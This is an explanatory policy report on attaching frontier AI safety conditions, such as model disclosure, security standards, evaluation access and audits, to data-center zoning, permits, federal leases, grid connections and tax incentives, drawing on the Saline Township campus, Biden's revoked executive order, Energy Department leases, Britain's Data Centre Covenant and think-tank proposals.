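# Attaching frontier AI safety conditions to data-center approvals and incentives

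## What does it mean to attach AI safety conditions to a data center?

A data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of computers and the power supply, cooling and network links they need. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), rely on the largest data centers to train models and run them for customers. Data-center builders in turn rely on governments. They need zoning approval and environmental permits, and they need a great deal of electricity on terms that a state regulator often has to approve. They usually ask for a tax break as well, and a few want to build on public land.

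A government attaches an AI safety condition when it grants one of those approvals or benefits only to a company that accepts an obligation about AI models or their developer. For example, a state might exempt a data center from sales tax only if the developer that uses it publishes how it tests its models for dangerous abilities. American officials already routinely attach conditions to data centers on water, noise, jobs and electricity costs. A condition about AI models is more unusual because a model is not part of the building, and the company that trained it is often not the one applying for the approval or benefit.

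### The approvals, one by one

Saline Township, a farming community outside Ann Arbor, Michigan, is the site of a campus that will draw about 1.4 gigawatts, as much as a million homes. OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) announced it that October as part of the company's partnership with Oracle, the software and cloud company. (Stargate is OpenAI's name for its data-center building program.)

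A developer cannot put a data center on farmland until the local government rezones it, but in Saline Township the local government's refusal lasted only about a month. The township board rejected the rezoning in September 2025. The landowners and the developer, a property company called Related Digital, sued under Michigan's ban on exclusionary zoning, which bars a local government from shutting out a lawful land use altogether if there is land for it and a demonstrated need. The township settled the next month. According to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026), the township had to let the project go ahead, and Related Digital pledged $10 million to the township, protection for local water and a fund for eventually dismantling the data center.

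Environmental permits came from the state. Michigan's Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy (EGLE) issued an air permit on January 13, 2026, for 14 diesel backup generators and a diesel fire pump, and three days later issued a permit that let the developer destroy about nine acres of wetlands in exchange for acquiring nearly 14 acres elsewhere (Planet Detroit, 2026). According to EGLE's *FAQ* on data centers, the agency evaluates whether the proposed activity meets the environmental standards in state law. After issuing a permit, EGLE inspects the site and can take enforcement action.

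Interconnection, the process and contract by which a very large customer or a power plant joins the grid, involves the utility first and its regulator second. At Saline, the utility, DTE Electric, negotiated special contracts, and the state regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission, approved them with conditions on December 18, 2025. The commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) lists the terms. The main contract runs for at least 19 years, compared with five for an ordinary large customer. The customer pays for at least 80% of the power it has reserved, whether or not it uses it, and owes up to ten years of minimum bills if it closes early. In a shortage, DTE must cut off the data center before any other customer. The commission added that it has no authority over where data centers go, how companies build them or what water they use. Michigan's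 attorney general has since appealed the approval, arguing that the commission should have held a full hearing with outside testimony.

Tax relief comes from both state and local government. The state waives its 6% sales and use tax on equipment for data centers certified by the Michigan Strategic Fund, a state body. The Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Enterprise Data Center Sales & Use Tax Exemption* page lists the requirements: at least $250 million of investment, at least 30 well-paid jobs that last until 2050, a green building certificate, clean energy purchases, and an annual report showing that the company still qualifies. Property tax relief is partly a local decision. In July 2026 the Saline board approved an abatement that Oracle had sought, but cut the benefit by using a $4.8 billion valuation instead of Oracle's $43 billion. It also added a clawback, which lets governments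 demand the money back if the project breaks certain promises. The board had little room to ask for more because the settlement had already obliged it to approve the abatement and construction was under way.

The Saline site is on private land. On public land, the government is also the landlord. In January 2025, the Biden administration called for AI safety terms in leases on federal land. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. NNSA (2026) said this was not yet a final award.

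No single official approves a data center. A township board, an environmental agency, a utility regulator and a development fund each decide one piece, on different dates and by different tests. None of the tests at Saline concerned AI models. States divide these decisions differently, but the general pattern is common. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a toolkit for campaigners, describes local governments as having "significant authority" over approvals and the federal role as "limited but important".

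### Who applies and who trains the model

OpenAI did not apply for any of the Saline approvals described above. Related Digital sought the rezoning and the environmental permits. DTE submitted its power contracts with Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary, to the regulator. Oracle requested the property-tax abatement. In *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*, Pitcock (2025), an Oracle senior vice president, wrote that Oracle is the future tenant and will equip and run the data center, and that OpenAI is Oracle's customer. The $16 billion project has equity from funds affiliated with Blackstone and debt anchored by PIMCO, according to ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals*.

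There are therefore four roles to keep apart:

- The landowner sells or leases the site.
- The data-center operator owns or runs the building and its power supply. At Saline, Related Digital develops the building and Oracle will operate it.
- The cloud company owns the computers and rents out their use. Here that is Oracle again.
- The frontier developer trains and runs models on those computers.

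The builder can be the named applicant outside Michigan too. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the data-center company Vantage filed the air-permit applications for 45 diesel generators, according to the Wisconsin DNR's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal* page.

Sometimes one company fills most of the roles. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that about 60% of data centers belonged to the company whose hardware was inside, and that specialist landlords ran the other 40% for tenants. Those figures are old and cover the whole industry, including banks and websites, so they are weak evidence about the newest AI campuses. But Google and Meta build their own data centers, and when either applies for a permit, the applicant and the AI developer are the same company or closely related ones, which makes a safety condition much simpler.

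At a site like Saline, a safety condition would have to reach OpenAI, because Related Digital, the applicant, has no model to test and a permit term requiring it to test one would have no effect. Officials could insist that OpenAI sign an agreement itself, or they could require Related Digital to pass the obligation down through its lease and then through Oracle's contract with OpenAI. There is precedent for passing terms through another company. The utility commission, which regulates DTE, made its approval depend on DTE's written acceptance of conditions about how DTE would serve Oracle's subsidiary. But those terms passed through only one company and concerned electricity, which DTE controls. A township that wanted to reach OpenAI this way would need both Related Digital and Oracle to pass on a requirement about a product that neither of them makes.

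### Possible conditions, from weakest to strongest

A government might ask for conditions ranging from a line on a form to a veto over a product. The table uses Saline as a hypothetical example, but nobody imposed any of these terms there.

| Condition | What it would require | Who could comply at Saline |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of use | Tell the authority which developers use the site, and whether they train models there or only run them | Oracle, with information from OpenAI |
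| Security standards | Protect models, chips and data from theft or tampering | Oracle for the building and machines, OpenAI for its own staff and systems |
| Published safety framework | State publicly which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them | OpenAI |
| Evaluation access | Let a government body or outside evaluator test a model for dangerous abilities | OpenAI |
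| Outside audit | Let an independent auditor check whether the developer did what it promised | OpenAI, with some records from Oracle |
| Duty to withhold | Keep an unsafe model out of use until the developer has fixed the problem | OpenAI |

The ranking reflects how much control over its models the developer gives up, not cost. Guarding a model against a determined foreign intelligence service could easily cost more than publishing a safety framework, which many developers do anyway.

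Disclosure matters because officials do not always know whom they are dealing with. *Through 300+ Bills, US Lawmakers Juggle Data Center Priorities* (Bernard, 2025) notes that developers sometimes make local governments sign non-disclosure agreements, and the public version of the Saline power contracts is heavily redacted. Without disclosure, a government cannot tell whom to address the other five conditions to. Security standards are the only other condition that a data-center operator could largely meet by itself, which makes them the easiest to include in a permit or lease. They are also the narrowest condition, since a well-guarded model can still be dangerous.

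From the third row on, the obligation falls on the developer, and each step addresses a weakness in the one before. A developer that must publish a framework can publish a weak one. Evaluation access gives outsiders their own evidence about the model, but the developer can ignore their findings. An audit catches broken commitments, but it covers only commitments the developer chose to make. Only the duty to withhold an unsafe model requires the developer to act on a bad finding, and someone has to decide what counts as unsafe and on what evidence. A five-member township board won't make that decision itself, so it would have to rely on a state or federal body or a private evaluator.

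### One site or the whole company

Each of these conditions could cover only what happens at one data center (a site-level condition) or everything the developer does, at any location (a company-wide condition).

Nearly everything in the Saline settlement is site-level. Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed* reports that the court judgment finalizing the settlement imposed environmental and design conditions on the campus. Oracle promises to recirculate the cooling liquid and keep buildings at least 75 feet from the road. Site-level conditions are right for such matters because the noise and runoff begin at the site.

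A trained model is a set of files, so a developer can train it in one state, copy it to another and serve users in all fifty. OpenAI counted Saline, at a little over one gigawatt, as part of more than eight gigawatts of planned Stargate capacity. If Michigan required outside testing of every model trained at Saline, OpenAI could comply fully while training its riskiest model at another campus and using Saline for something else. A duty to withhold a model at a single site would be even odder, because Michigan residents could still use that model through a data center in Texas.

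Disclosure and physical security conditions make sense at a single site, although a thief kept out of one building may try another that holds the same model. A safety framework or an audit is hard to apply to anything less than the whole company. This makes local approvals awkward to use, because the conditions that would matter most for safety have the least to do with the land, water or power that the official is deciding about. A company-wide condition also asks far more of the developer in return for one building, which gives it more reason to build somewhere else.

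### Why the idea arose in 2026

A condition matters only if the company needs the approval and might not get it. For years this was rarely true, because states were competing to offer data centers tax breaks. In 2026 refusals became common. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counted at least 15 states that had considered a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, by late July. New York's governor had paused for up to a year state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, and Maine's governor had vetoed a pause passed by the legislature. Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had adopted a moratorium or a ban by October 7, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Ortiz's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) found that local officials in California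 alone had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans between June and October 22.

Voters were harsher on data centers than officials. Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, became the first in the country to ban them by public vote, and only another vote can lift the ban, Governing reported. The ban passed by an official tally of 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose the restrictive side in 40, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). Of the 38 measures on the list in September, 31 had come from citizens' petitions. Pauses have continued since the vote. On November 9, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to the end of June 2027, according to *More cities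 move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

Local bans may not have made approvals very scarce. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. Many of the towns that acted probably had no large project to consider. The industry as a whole can still build, and any bargaining power belongs to places that have something a developer cannot easily find elsewhere, such as a site with a gigawatt of power available soon.

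The people who created that bargaining power mostly wanted things other than AI safety. Monterey Park's measure promised to protect air, drinking water, public health and utility rates. Voters elsewhere worried about water and electricity demand, noise, land and the strain on local grids, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). State legislators had similar concerns. In August 2025, Bernard sorted more than 300 data-center bills into ten categories, including fees, tax incentives, the environment and grid capacity. None of the categories covered the safety of AI models. A rare bill that combines opposition to data centers with AI safety is the one by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would halt construction until Congress passes AI safety legislation. Brookings did find some residents who worry that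 AI will take jobs or that technology companies are gaining too much power, but a safety audit of OpenAI would address neither concern.

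## Has any government tied data-center approval to AI safety?

The United States did so once, but only on paper. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land for AI data centers and, with some room for discretion, to put AI safety terms in the leases. President Trump revoked the order that July, before the Energy Department had invited any proposals. Governments have since offered data centers land and grid connections on conditions that include security, but none of the later schemes in the table requires a company to open its models to testing in exchange.

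| Scheme | What the company gets | Terms about AI models or their developer |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on federal land, January 2025 (revoked) | A lease, with help on permits and grid connection | Safety condition: security standards and government evaluation of models |
| US Energy Department's request for proposals at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 2025 | A lease | Security condition only |
| UK Data Centre Covenant, October 2026 | Faster grid connection and planning support | Security condition only, and a loose one |
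| Senator Warner's tax bill, S.5054, July 2026 | A faster tax write-off | Neither |
| Senator Warner's model-access bill, S.5061, July 2026 | Nothing | Neither: the bill would regulate developers directly, with no approval or benefit attached |

### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), six days before leaving office. It gave each department until the end of February to find, if possible, at least three sites, until the end of March to invite bids, and until the end of June to announce winners. Each site had to suit a "frontier AI data center", one capable of developing a model roughly as advanced as the best of its time. The order set no threshold in megawatts or computing power, so the definition would have kept up as models improved.

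The government offered speed more than money. Winning developers had to pay fair market value for the land, as well as the costs of environmental reviews, transmission lines and eventual decommissioning. In return, federal agencies would prioritize their permits, aiming to issue all of them by the end of 2025, and the Energy Department would work with grid operators to connect the sites by the end of 2027. Power is hard enough to get on that schedule that a developer might well have accepted conditions in exchange for it.

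Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site and propose security measures, including rules on access for people and materials. The departments would then weigh 16 criteria. Two of these were "safety and security measures" at the site and the applicant's plans to commercialize or deploy what it developed there, including model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). No criterion mentioned willingness to withhold a dangerous model.

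Section 4(h) of the order set out ten terms for the leases. Most covered matters such as construction dates, clean power, American-made chips and computing time for startups. Three dealt directly with model security or evaluation.

Term (iv) required the leaseholder to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security that protected model weights as well as buildings and machines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI Safety Institute, which was set up to test advanced models, would choose the standards. In the same order, Biden gave the Defense Department a year to write tougher regulations, with penalties, for computing hardware on its sites. He told the Energy Department to impose substantively the same rules on its own land as far as the law allowed. Trump revoked the order almost six months before the Defense Department's deadline.

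Term (v) came closest to what AI safety advocates want. It required companies that owned or operated a frontier data center on federal land to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". These were meant to assess "national-security or other significant risks", a phrase broad enough to cover both a model that evades human control and one that helps someone build a weapon. But a memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do, without binding either. The order did not specify how much access the institute would get or whether testing had to come before release. Refusing to sign would have breached a company's lease, but the company might have been able to sign and then cooperate grudgingly without breaching it.

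Term (vii) combined safety with national-security goals. It required leaseholders to help the government use AI for national security, military preparedness and intelligence, "with appropriate safeguards". They had to take part in regular assessments of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites, and to offer the government those models on terms no less favorable than market rates. The White House's announcement of the order, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described evaluations that would look for both safety and security risks and ways a model could advance national-security objectives, so the same assessment could find a model dangerous and recommend that the Pentagon buy it.

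A fourth term, (vi), dealt with foreign influence. Companies had to report who was financing the site and the models running on it, and to limit the role of anyone the Secretary of Defense or Energy considered a security risk.

### How far the terms reached

The order partly closed the loophole of training a risky model at another site. Its evaluation term covered models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", as well as models handled in the course of work there. If a developer had trained a model in Texas and then copied it to a federal site to serve customers, the term would have covered it. By testing the model because it was at one site, the government would also have learned how it behaves everywhere else.

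A model that was never on federal land was not covered. The recurring assessments in term (vii) were even easier to avoid, because they covered only models developed on federal sites.

The order was less precise about which company it bound. It required private parties "owning or operating" the data center to sign the memorandum, and it defined those parties as companies with a contract with one of the two departments. It also let one company own the facility and another operate it. If a project like the one in Saline Township had been built on federal land, Related Digital would have leased the site and Oracle would have run the data center, so those two companies, and not OpenAI, would have signed a memorandum about evaluating models. The departments could have required OpenAI to sign as well, and they would have known who the developer was because the selection criteria covered an applicant's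 "partner organizations". But the order did not require them to make the developer a party to the contract.

The departments also had discretion over whether to include the terms, which the order required only "to the extent consistent with" their legal powers and, where appropriate, with the public interest or the country's defense and security. The legal-powers condition is routine, since a president cannot order an agency to exceed its authority. The public-interest condition gave the departments more discretion. A Secretary who thought model evaluations would harm the country by slowing construction could have left the evaluations out and still claimed to be following the order.

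The order covered three of the six kinds of condition described earlier: disclosure of use, security standards and evaluation access. It did not call for a published safety framework or an outside audit, and none of its ten terms required a developer to withhold a model. If the AI Safety Institute had found that a model gave useful help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer could still have released it without breaking any of the terms.

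### Federal leases since the revocation

The order stayed in force for the first six months of Trump's presidency, but the leasing program missed its March deadline for inviting bids and did not reach the bidding stage. In April 2025 the US Department of Energy asked companies for information about building AI infrastructure on its land, but said it was not yet soliciting proposals. In June the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On July 23 Trump revoked Biden's order by signing Executive Order 14318, on speeding up federal permits for data centers.

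The Energy Department first invited proposals that September, for Idaho National Laboratory. *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (US Department of Energy, 2025) described this as the first such solicitation under Trump, so the department never signed a lease under the order. Even if it had, the evaluation term might have had little effect, because testing would happen only if a government body wanted to do it, and a lease lasts through several presidencies.

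Leasing itself went ahead. The Energy Department and its nuclear weapons agency sought proposals for four sites between early September and the end of October 2025: Idaho, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The Paducah announcement, the US Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), cited three Trump orders as its basis, including the one that revoked Biden's order.

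The US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge solicitation, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), requires bidders to submit a security plan covering cyber, physical, supply-chain and other security risks. The department expects to refine the plan with the winner on the basis of existing standards. Reviews continue for the life of the lease, which the department may terminate if it finds a significant risk that the company cannot sufficiently reduce. Bidders must be under majority American ownership and control. They must also disclose the foreign connections of every participant in the project and report any changes to those connections within 15 business days.

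This is a real security condition, and it is firmer than Biden's in that the solicitation states explicitly that a company could lose its lease. It is vaguer about what needs protecting, since the requirements for the security plan do not mention model weights. Security also counts for little in choosing a winner. The security plan is one of 17 elements of the "project plan", which is one of the two least important of the department's five selection factors. The most important are the bidder's finances and the return to the government.

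The general lease requirements and the required contents of a proposal do not include testing models for dangerous abilities. Yet the department has most of the powers it would need to enforce a testing requirement. It asks bidders to describe how the data center will be used and by whom, so it would probably learn the developer's name. It can refuse any sublease for "any justifiable reason", enter the property, and end the lease. Federal purchasing rules do not apply because this is a real-estate deal. The department negotiates the final terms with each winner, and an energy secretary could propose a testing requirement in those negotiations.

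So far the department has focused on other sites. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds, August 2026) reported that the department had received proposals for Oak Ridge and was turning them down for now, while it worked to complete and sign leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio.

At Paducah, the US Department of Energy chose the investment company Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus and NextEra Energy to build the power supply. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected completion date. The commitments it describes are about energy and jobs. The project would generate and store more power than the campus needs, send the excess to the grid, and create about 600 permanent jobs. The department's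 earlier *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer* did call for security plans. But the announcement names no frontier developer, so the department would have to find out whose models to evaluate before it could add an evaluation term at Paducah.

The lease at Savannah River is also still under negotiation. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that Amentum would lease the land in phases and build two gigawatts of generation on the site. These negotiations are the best opportunity to attach a safety condition on federal land, but the opportunity may be short, because once a lease is signed, adding a term would need the tenant's agreement.

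### Britain's covenant

The British government has created something close to the bargain that AI safety advocates have in mind, but for other purposes. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (October 28, 2026) sets five tests that all data centers are "encouraged" to meet and that "strategic" data centers must meet to qualify for extra government help.

The help is valuable because grid connections are what developers find hardest to get. *Data centres* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, explains that Britain has about two gigawatts of data-center capacity, that the government wants six by 2030, and that permission to connect to the grid can take years. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog's summary of the document, ministers can reserve a grid connection for a strategic site, give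 it capacity that other projects have released, or help it take over another data center's connection contract. For "exceptionally strategic" projects, they may also allow temporary power generation on site.

Four of the tests concern electricity bills, local communities, the environment and jobs. For example, new facilities should be designed so that cooling and other overheads add no more than 30% to the electricity the computers use, and strategic sites should have a plan, agreed with local people, for investment in things like transport and parks.

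The fifth test is security. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, data centers should give the National Health Service and other public bodies secure and reliable access to computing. They should also cooperate with the National Cyber Security Centre and similar technical bodies, give the government relevant information, and join exercises on which essential services to prioritize. Most of this is about keeping hospitals running in a crisis. Working with the cyber security agency could help protect models from theft, so the test is loosely a condition on model security. "Relevant information" might one day include information about models, but the summary doesn't suggest that ministers meant this.

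Model testing is a surprising omission because Britain already has a government body that does it. The covenant's introduction praises the country's "world-leading AI Security Institute", which tests frontier models with the cooperation of their developers. Ministers could have made that cooperation a condition of a fast grid connection. One likely reason they did not is that they are trying to attract data centers. The Treasury presents the six gigawatts as necessary for secure access to AI models within the country, and a government that wants to triple its capacity in four years would be reluctant to turn projects away.

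Critics doubt that even the existing tests will matter. *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) takes its title from a quote by Kat Jones of the campaign group Action to Protect Rural Scotland. Her objections are about climate and energy, but the same worry would apply to a safety test. The covenant is voluntary, and Bot Mutiny found no penalty for failing it. A company that fails only loses the extra help. That could be a serious loss for a developer facing years in the queue for power, but a company that already has a connection can ignore the covenant.

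The covenant is also unfinished, because the government has yet to define "strategic" or publish the "additional criteria" that strategic projects will have to meet. It could include cooperation with the AI Security Institute in those criteria. This would be a safety condition in the full sense, and Parliament would not have to make the covenant compulsory first.

### Separate laws for buildings and models

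US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a conditional benefit for data centers and government access to frontier models, but in two separate bills that don't tie one to the other. Both bills were part of a package he announced on July 21, 2026. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes their terms.

Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, S.5054, would generally deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers unless they earned a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for green buildings, or met an equivalent standard. Bonus depreciation lets a business deduct a large part of an asset's cost in its first year of use instead of spreading the deduction over many years, which is worth a great deal for a building full of expensive chips. The condition applies only to the building, so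 a developer could train a very dangerous model in a qualifying data center and still claim the full benefit.

The same bill would require every data center of 25 megawatts or more to report on its water, electricity, backup generators and emissions, with penalties of up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report. It would also override confidentiality agreements that prevent these disclosures, which would help towns that have signed such agreements with developers. However, it would not require data centers to report who uses their computers or for what purpose.

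The Secure AI Act, S.5061, would require a developer to give the National Security Agency its model's weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The requirement would apply to any model that performs well on tasks posing serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety, or that someone could modify to do so. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the guidance that testing produces. An order that Trump issued in June 2026 only invites developers to hand over models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

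Warner's access rule is much more specific than Biden's memorandum, with a deadline, a fine, and a list of the files the developer must hand over. Like the memorandum, it would not require the developer to get approval before releasing the model or to fix anything the agency found, though the agency could offer guidance. King & Spalding thought both bills unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends, though the issues may return in 2027.

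It makes sense to keep the bills separate because the company that claims depreciation is the owner of the building or the chips, which at a site like Saline is not OpenAI. A direct rule reaches the developer wherever it trains and whoever owns the hardware. Congress also seems to gain little by using the tax break, since it would have to pass a law either way. Conditions are more useful to officials who control something a developer needs but have no general power to regulate AI models, such as a department with land to lease or a British minister who allocates grid connections.

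The European Union already regulates AI developers directly. Its AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The EU also plans to help fund "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centers. A company that trained such a model in a gigafactory and sold it in Europe would have to meet those requirements even if its agreement with the gigafactory contained no safety terms.

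## What conditions have been proposed?

Advocates have gone only slightly further than governments. The most detailed proposal, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would give AI companies faster access to power in exchange for much stronger security, but no other safety measures. Conditions on grid connection could cover more, but that idea is still an outline. Another suggestion, adding a clause about untested models to county data-center bans, would mainly serve to prompt debate. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) sets strict terms for federal land and money, most of them about energy, labor and public ownership. The *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would subsidize safety research through the tax code, without involving data centers.

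| Proposal | Favor granted | Obligation | Reach | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Compute Zones | Faster permits, plus loans and equipment for power plants | Security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers | Builders, operators and users of data centers in the zones | Federal agencies, which would also try to break in |
| Safety conditions on grid connection | A connection, or a faster or more reliable one | Disclose who uses the site and for what, and prove that safeguards work | Very large sites that need the grid | An AI safety or cybersecurity authority |
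| Untested-model clause in a county ban | None | Do not ship untested models to the county | In theory, any AI company with customers there | Nobody in particular |
| Public-benefit conditions | Federal land or existing federal aid | Public ownership on federal land; terms on energy, labor and disclosure | Mostly the site, with some rules for the parent company | A federal agency, using independent data |
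| Tax credit for security research | 25% of qualifying spending | Spend more each year, publish the results and keep a public safety framework | Company-wide | The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) |

### Rewards for security and safety work

IFP says a market failure leads AI developers to spend too little on preventing model theft. If foreign spies steal a frontier model, they can run it for far less than it cost to train, and much of the harm falls on the public, but the developer has to spend the time and money to prevent the theft. IFP argues that American developers are also racing one another, so a company that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind rivals that don't. Each company therefore spends too little, even if all of them would prefer that everyone spent more.

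The proposed fix is for the government to give companies that invest in security faster access to power, which is what they need most. Speed matters much more to them than the price of power. IFP estimated that a data center using Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over four years, while the electricity for each chip cost about $550 a year. Free electricity would therefore save a company only about 5%, whereas a year's wait for power could leave a building full of expensive chips idle. The time companies gain by getting power sooner may make up for the delay that security measures cause.

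In Special Compute Zones, the federal government would help companies build clusters of linked computers that draw at least five gigawatts, about 50 times as much as the largest clusters in early 2025. The president would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defense, to have suppliers fill orders for gas turbines and transformers first and to lend money for new power plants. Agencies would also exempt more of the work from long environmental reviews.

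Datta (2025), one of the people behind the proposal, discussed it in the talk *Compute in America* and gave an example of the delays that the government could remove. The Cardinal-Hickory transmission line entered its public approval process in 2014 and was not completed until 2024, partly because of lawsuits. If the government can offer more certainty and speed, Datta said, "it can require adequate security in return."

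IFP also suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the federal government override local zoning. This would strengthen the federal government's bargaining position at the expense of local governments, which could no longer demand conditions in return for zoning approval.

In return for the help, the builders, operators and users of these data centers would have to secure their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers. Because the requirement includes users, at a site like Saline it would cover OpenAI as well as Related Digital and Oracle. Biden's order on federal land did not clearly cover users.

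IFP lists existing standards that companies should meet, including the highest level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors and the strictest baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified government data. It admits that these standards would not fully protect an AI data center, so it proposes that the government also help directly. The National Security Agency and others would stage attacks on the data centers to find weaknesses, the FBI would help screen staff, and intelligence agencies would track equipment shipments to prevent tampering.

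The list is partly a response to Biden's order, whose security requirements IFP called "not yet sufficient" to prevent the theft of important American technology. The order left agencies to choose the standards later, so nobody knows how strong they would have been. IFP also complained that the order did too little about permits and equipment shortages, and that it required clean power even though gas turbines would be quicker to install.

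IFP uses the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, as a model for dealing with companies that break their promises. Under that law, the Commerce Department can demand regular security reports and claw back money. Clawbacks work well for loans, but it's hard to see how the government would claw back a faster permit, since the company keeps the time it saved. The government could instead hold back some support until a company passes a security test. IFP already suggests paying out some energy loans in stages as a project reaches milestones, and the test could be one of them.

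The race argument also applies to safety testing. A developer that delays a release for two months of tests risks falling behind, and most of the benefit goes to other people. IFP applies the argument only to security, which is easier to ask for because companies already want to protect their models from theft. A safety test, by contrast, may give a company a reason not to sell its model at all. IFP's aims also differ from those of many AI safety advocates. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal by IFP's Tim Fist, argues that developing frontier models in America preserves the option of withholding them from the country's adversaries. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast may dislike the bargain, because it rewards better security by helping companies build bigger clusters sooner.

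ARI also blames commercial pressure for underinvestment in safety, but it would offer companies a tax credit instead of speed. Its main example is OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety research team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later. The credit would cover 25% of spending in eight areas of research, including security, alignment with human values, and privacy. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a Responsible Scaling Policy (a safety framework). The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult technical agencies. It would expire after ten years.

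A tax credit avoids the problem of who owns the building, since the developer claims it for its own research, wherever that takes place. ARI's two-page outline does not specify whether the credit covers all of a developer's safety spending or only the increase. If spending rose from $100 million to $140 million, the credit would be worth $35 million under the first reading and $10 million under the second. Under either reading, the requirement that budgets rise could produce odd results. The developer would get nothing if it spent $140 million again the following year, while a company that cut its safety budget and then restored it would qualify.

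ARI's categories are also broad enough that a company could claim credit for privacy research it would have done anyway. The outline lists what a safety framework must contain but includes no penalty for ignoring one. The IRS can check what a company spent on researchers, but it would need help judging whether their work made a model safer. If the race is mostly about time, as IFP argues, a 25% discount may not change much, because the developer would still face the delay.

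### The grid as a checkpoint

A data center needs electricity for as long as it runs, so a condition on power could last longer than one on a construction permit. *Ulrik Horn's Shortform*, a post by a self-described grid expert, argues that electricity rules are a good route to AI safety because governments already regulate the grid heavily and few people pay attention when the rules change. For example, officials could require a "kill switch" for data centers to protect the grid, and the military might gain access to it.

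Horn puts electricity at about 25% of a data center's cost, and IFP puts it at 5%. IFP's figure is easier to trust because IFP shows its calculation, but the disagreement matters little here because even a company that can easily afford electricity cannot run without it. The low profile that Horn likes is a bigger problem. A regulator who orders a switch for the sake of the grid may have no authority to use it for anything else, and a company that discovered the real purpose would have a good argument in court.

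A more open approach would make AI safety an explicit part of connecting very large data centers. The operator would first disclose who owns the site, who its main customers are, whether they will train frontier models there or only run them, and how someone could shut the site down. This would cover the disclosure condition described earlier and some of the security condition.

Grid engineers are not qualified to judge AI models, so a different body would have to check the operator's claims. Utilities often wait for an electrical or fire inspector to approve a new building before they switch on the power, and they don't repeat the inspection. An AI safety or cybersecurity agency could fill the inspector's role for data centers, using outside audits, records of who used the computers, and evidence that developers had tested their models. The evidence of testing would bring the scheme closer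 to a full safety condition than anything in IFP's plan.

Few states, if any, have an agency that could do this. An industry body might do it instead. Leading AI companies have proposed one modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers, and King & Spalding mentions reports that the Treasury secretary has discussed the idea with the industry. A utility commission could rely on that body's approval, but AI companies would in effect be inspecting themselves.

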